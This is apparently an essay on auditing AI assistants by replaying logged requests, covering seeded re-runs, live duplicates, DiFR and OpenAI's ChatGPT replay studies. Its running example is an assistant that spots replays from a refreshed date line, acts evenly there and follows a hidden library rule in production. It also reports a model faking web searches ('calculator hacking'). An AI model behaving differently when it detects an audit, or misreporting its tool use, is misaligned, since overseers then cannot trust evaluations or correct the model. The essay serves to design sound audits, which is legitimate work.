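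Later methods allow for the many legitimate ways to serve one model. *API-TAIL* (2026) met its false-alarm limit on all 26 ordinary honest services it tested and could detect a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests. These methods were built to detect a substituted model, which usually changes many answers in the same direction, but a hidden rule for choosing libraries might not change answers that way.

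### What the logged answer cannot reveal

The formula for the discrepancy includes the production match rate, which takes at least two production answers to the same input to estimate. The log has one. When the replays are even over 16 libraries, the logged answer doesn't help at all with the missing term, because

A = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₆)/16 = 1/16

whatever the production probabilities are. The match count is informative when replays repeat themselves, but it says nothing about production when they look perfectly random, which is exactly when the auditor is about to pass the assistant.

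If the harness refreshes the date line, the assistant can recognize a replay because the date line is later than the dates in the request. It then chooses evenly among the 16 libraries, so all the replays look random. In production, it chooses by the remainder when the request's length is divided by 16. The length of the request therefore determines each user's library, yet the logged answer matches a replay one time in 16, as it would with an honest assistant.

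The other comparisons don't detect the problem either. Each library makes up about 6.25% of both the log and the replays, so the totals agree. The rank test passes because the logged libraries are spread over all the positions. Both tests would detect an assistant that always picked library 7 in production, since library 7 would make up the whole log. A more sophisticated statistic can't help unless the auditor guesses the rule, because Garg and colleagues proved that one draw per source can't distinguish fixed choices that vary between sources from random ones.

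The auditor therefore needs either a second answer from production or a record of the random numbers behind the first.

### Requests that recur

Some users send identical requests. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that 3% of the WildChat conversations sampled consisted of a single message that only greeted the model. At that rate, 100,000 conversations would include 3,000 such greetings, many of them probably identical.

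If two users' complete inputs were identical, their logged answers are two production samples for the same input. An assistant that computes its choice of library from the request will have given both users the same library, and the auditor can see this in the log without a replay. The auditor has to exclude answers served from a response cache, because those would match even if the assistant picked the library at random.

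This check covers little of the traffic because the whole input has to recur, including the date, any user identifier and the hidden instructions. If a product puts the user's name in every prompt, inputs may never recur between users. Requests that do recur tend to be short and common, such as greetings, which don't involve choosing a library. An assistant could also learn which requests are popular and draw evenly only when answering those.

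### Requests sent twice through the live system

A developer can create recurrences on purpose by having the serving system send a small random share of incoming requests to the model twice, with the same date, identifiers and hidden instructions. The system then picks one of the two answers at random, with equal odds, to show the user. Because it picks only after the model has produced both answers, neither answer can depend on which one the user will see.

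Comparing the two answers to each duplicated request measures the production match rate directly. Under the rule based on request length, all 1,000 duplicated requests would produce matching answers, compared with about 62 under an even draw. The system has to keep both copies of a request away from the response cache and give each its own copy of any stored memory. For an agent, the system should request the next action twice but carry out only the one chosen by the coin toss.

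Live duplicates can't fully replace replays, because the system must choose which requests to duplicate before the model answers. An auditor who becomes suspicious in December can't duplicate a request from October. The choice must also leave no trace in the input, or the model could behave well only on duplicated requests. In practice, an auditor can duplicate a modest number of live requests, replay the same inputs later, and check whether the two match rates agree.

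With more than two live answers per request, the auditor can compare the two distributions input by input. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) does this for services that resell access to other companies' models. For each prompt, a chi-squared test compares the answers from a trusted source with those from the reseller and gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the two distributions were the same. The paper then merges the p-values with the Cauchy combination test. In its equally weighted form, this computes

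T = the average of tan(π(½ − pⱼ)) over all prompts j

and converts T back into a single p-value, ½ − arctan(T)/π. One value of 10⁻⁶ among 100 otherwise unremarkable ones gives a combined value of about 10⁻⁴. A method that keeps a single extreme result visible suits replay audits, because an assistant may follow its rule on only a few inputs.

Isolated reruns can also miss ordinary faults that depend on what the system processed earlier. *TokTier* (2026), a paper on faster tokenization, reports such a fault in a widely used tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens. After the tokenizer had processed an opening passage of at least 4,096 characters, it could return different tokens for the same later text. Tests that started a fresh copy of the program each time all passed. But when the researchers replayed whole sessions, the tokenizer's output differed from their own version's in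 39 of the 40 sessions they sampled.

The wrong output had the right number of tokens, so comparing lengths would not have caught it. A harness that stores the text and tokenizes it again in a fresh program could send the model different tokens from those it received in production. Storing the tokens avoids this.

### Re-running an input with its recorded seed

The remaining option is to record the seed of each production call. A re-run with the same weights, input, settings and random numbers should then return the logged answer itself rather than a new sample.

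In the example with the refreshed date, the re-run uses the user's random numbers, but the assistant now draws evenly. It picks the logged library one time in 16, so about 94% of the inputs fail the check. These failures show that production and replay differ, even though their totals agree exactly.

A successful re-run doesn't show that the choice was random, because a fixed rule also gives the same answer twice. So the auditor also needs to replay the input with fresh seeds.

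| What happened in production and replay | Logged answer matches a fresh-seed replay | Seeded re-run reproduces the logged library | Two fresh-seed replays match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even draw in both | 1/16 | always | 1/16 |
| Library computed from the request in both | always | always | always |
| Computed in production, even draw in replay | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Even draw in both, but someone chose the seed to get a particular library | 1/16 | always | 1/16 |

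Numerical noise aside, only an honest draw or a chosen seed can pass both the seeded re-run and the fresh-seed replays.

One seed per input is enough because that seed was drawn at random. For a given input, let d be the share of seeds on which production and replay would pick different libraries. A re-run with the recorded seed then has probability d of picking a different library than production did. The total variation distance δ between the two library distributions is at most d, because only the seeds on which the picks differ can make an event's probability differ. The failure rate of seeded re-runs over a random sample of inputs therefore estimates an upper limit on the average δ.

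If 1,000 re-runs all reproduce the logged library, the average d is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The average match rate from fresh-seed replays is then within about 0.6 percentage points of the production average. The auditor therefore has evidence that δ is small and doesn't have to assume it.

The last row of the table shows what goes wrong if the seed was not drawn at random. Someone who controls the seeds can try one after another until an honest assistant returns the library they want, which takes 16 attempts on average, and then record the successful seed. The re-run reproduces the log perfectly and fresh seeds give an even spread, even though that person chose each user's library in advance. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) makes the same point about checking AI workflows in general. A rerun with recorded randomness checks consistency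 with the record but doesn't show where the randomness came from.

Neither the model nor anyone who has read the request should be able to influence the seed. To ensure this, the developer can generate a secret key, publish a cryptographic hash of it, and derive each seed from the key and a running request number. The hash commits the developer to the key without revealing it, and an auditor who later receives the key can recompute every seed. Every request number also has to appear in the log, because otherwise the system could silently discard answers and try new numbers until it got a favourable draw.

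### How DiFR allows for numerical noise

Exact reproduction is possible on tightly controlled machines. *EigenAI* (2026) ran identical software with recorded seeds on two servers with the same type of chip, and all 10,000 runs matched to the last bit. Between two types of chip, the model's raw scores differed by about 10⁻⁷.

Ordinary production rarely offers such control. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what an exact replay needs besides the seed, including driver versions, the state of the prefix cache, the order of requests and the other requests in the batch. Even a complete record doesn't guarantee an exact match. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) therefore advises measuring how much replays differ when nothing has been changed, and never reporting a difference smaller than that as an effect.

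A plain re-run is sensitive to this noise because one changed token alters everything after it. If 98% of tokens matched and mismatches were independent, a 300-token answer would be identical only about 0.2% of the time.

In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by feeding the logged input and answer into the model together and checking which token it would have picked at each position, given the logged tokens before it. A mismatch at one position then doesn't affect later ones. This is also faster than generating the answer again, since the model can process all the positions in parallel.

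The method uses the way many serving programs sample. They give each possible token i a total of

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's raw score for the token, T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution. The token with the highest total wins, which yields exactly the probabilities the model assigned. The recorded seed reproduces every gᵢ, so only noise in ℓᵢ can change the winner.

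For each logged token, DiFR computes a margin, which is the highest total in the re-run minus the logged token's total. The margin is zero if the re-run picks the same token, and small if noise has reversed the order of two nearly equal totals. A large margin means another token had a much higher total in the re-run. The verifier averages the margins over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

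Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models on 2,000 prompts, with about a million output tokens per configuration. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. Each figure is the probability that a batch from a faulty setup scored worse than an honest batch, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

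| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | Four-bit weights | Eight-bit storage of intermediate results | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.707 | 0.593 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

A wrong seed is easy to detect, so a developer could hardly invent seeds for an existing log. The small temperature change was hard to detect because the honest runs came from several hardware setups and so differed from one another. When the verifier used the same setup as production, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect that change too.

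Cross-entropy is a simpler statistic than DiFR. It measures how surprising the logged tokens are on average and doesn't need the seed, but it is easier to evade. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a degraded model until its average cross-entropy matched the undegraded model's, detection by cross-entropy fell almost to chance, while DiFR still worked.

### Finding one forced choice in a long answer

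DiFR's standard score averages over hundreds of tokens, but a library choice may depend on a single token. Suppose the temperature is 1, the re-run gives 16 one-token library names equal scores, and a hidden rule determined the logged name. The expected margin at that token is ln 16, or about 2.8, which adds less than 0.006 to the average for a 500-token program.

The auditor should therefore look at the margin at the point where the model chose the library, because noise rarely produces a large margin there. In an even draw, the two highest totals are within 0.01 of each other on only about 0.9% of inputs. An error of that size rarely changes which library is chosen, and when it does, the margin is tiny.

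In honest runs of Qwen3-8B on matching chips, about one token in 10,000 had a margin above 1.9. A forced choice among 16 equal libraries exceeds that value 69% of the time. If the rule affects 1% of inputs, checking the choice token on about 430 inputs finds at least one such margin with 95% probability. If choice tokens behaved like tokens in general, the false-alarm rate would be about 4%. They may not, so an auditor should calibrate the limit on honest choices of the same kind. (These figures leave out about five tokens in 10,000 that the re-run had excluded as too unlikely.)

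The decisive token may come well before the import line. If the assistant settled on library 9 in its reasoning, the re-run has that reasoning as context and also predicts library 9 at the import line. The suspicious margin is at the point where the assistant first committed to the library in its reasoning, so the log must include the reasoning.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a related experiment with a sampling bug that affected 1% of tokens. The ordinary average missed the mildest form of the bug on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but keeping only the most extreme margins detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

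Seeded re-runs can also reveal a changed input. Karvonen and colleagues compared five public services for Llama 3.1 8B with their own copy of the model at temperature zero, where no seed is needed. Two of the three services that differed most used an older chat template with an older system prompt. An updated date line would also make the outputs differ if it changed the assistant's choices.

DiFR needs the model's weights and its exact sampling procedure, so for a closed model only the developer, or someone with the developer's access, can use it. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject, but they expect DiFR to work with it if the server also records how it arrived at each token.

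### OpenAI's replays of ChatGPT conversations

The largest published comparison of replays with production used neither seeds nor repeated draws. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They kept each sampled conversation up to a user's message and had a model write the next answer. A grader then counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. (Their experiment with simulated tools for Codex was separate.)

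To see whether the replays looked like evaluations, the researchers had GPT-5.2 answer conversations from its own production traffic. Another copy of GPT-5.2 read the results and judged whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.38% of production conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% for traditional evaluations. Its mistakes on real traffic mostly involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

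The two low figures are close partly because both sets contain real users' messages. But with 300,000 production conversations and 224,000 replays, the gap of 0.26 percentage points is about four standard errors, so the two sets probably did differ slightly. Explicit reasoning about an alignment test was rare in both sets, but more common in production (0.018% of conversations) than in replays (0.007%).

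The researchers forecast a new model's behaviour by having it answer the previous model's conversations. Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, the forecast rates correlated at 0.91 with the rates after release, on a logarithmic scale. According to OpenAI, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

A high correlation is easier to achieve when the rates vary widely. For GPT-5.4 they ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 turns, so a forecast could be several times too high without lowering the correlation much. Assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's was also a strong forecast. The replays were more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but not on average. They did better where behaviour changed, and were more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

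The worst forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own production conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in production, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay environment or chance. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main fault was a mismatch between the replay and production sampling pipelines, which they have since fixed.

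An audit of randomness could therefore miss rare behaviour. If replay reduced the number of cases caused by a hidden library rule by the same proportion as the calculator forecast fell short, about 95% of them would disappear. The total variation distance could still be tiny, because a difference of 33.5 cases per 100,000 turns is only 0.03%.

Newer results are better. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5.5 answer its own past conversations and compared the rates of disallowed content with those in production. The rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors in the rarer categories. OpenAI considers this mostly consistent with noise.

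### From average rates to a single input

Matching average rates are good evidence that the replay system isn't broken, but they can't show that the choice on any one input was random. An assistant that picks libraries uniformly at random and one that computes the library from the request both use library 7 in about 6.25% of programs. A forecast of that rate could therefore be exactly right even if the replays chose at random and production did not.

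OpenAI's method could supply the missing evidence with a few additions. Generating a second answer to each conversation with the same model would show how often its answers match under replay. Recorded seeds or live duplicates would then show whether they match as often in production.

### What outsiders can learn from WildChat

Outside auditors can rarely see production logs, so Sheahan and Carroll tested whether WildChat could be used instead. The dataset contains a million conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The researchers took about 100,000 of them, had five newer OpenAI models write new final answers, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with estimates from production.

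The WildChat rates were typically within a factor of three of the production rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. Across three models, Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production conversations. The WildChat rates were much less accurate for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll attribute this to WildChat's short conversations, about two thirds of which had at most two user messages.

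An outsider could send each WildChat request to a public service several times and compute a match rate. They wouldn't need access to the model's reasoning or weights, because the library is visible in the finished program. This would also test the live serving system, but the outsider would have to rule out a response cache as the cause of any matches.

However, the result would describe the assistant's choices on WildChat, not on its current users' requests. Real people wrote the WildChat messages, but they wrote them to older models, and the outsider's software assembles the rest of the input. The conversations are also public, so a newer model may have seen them in training and could treat them differently. They therefore count as test inputs in a replay audit, not production inputs. Replaying them can reveal that an assistant is predictable everywhere, but an assistant that chooses evenly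 among its options on WildChat could still follow a fixed rule in production.
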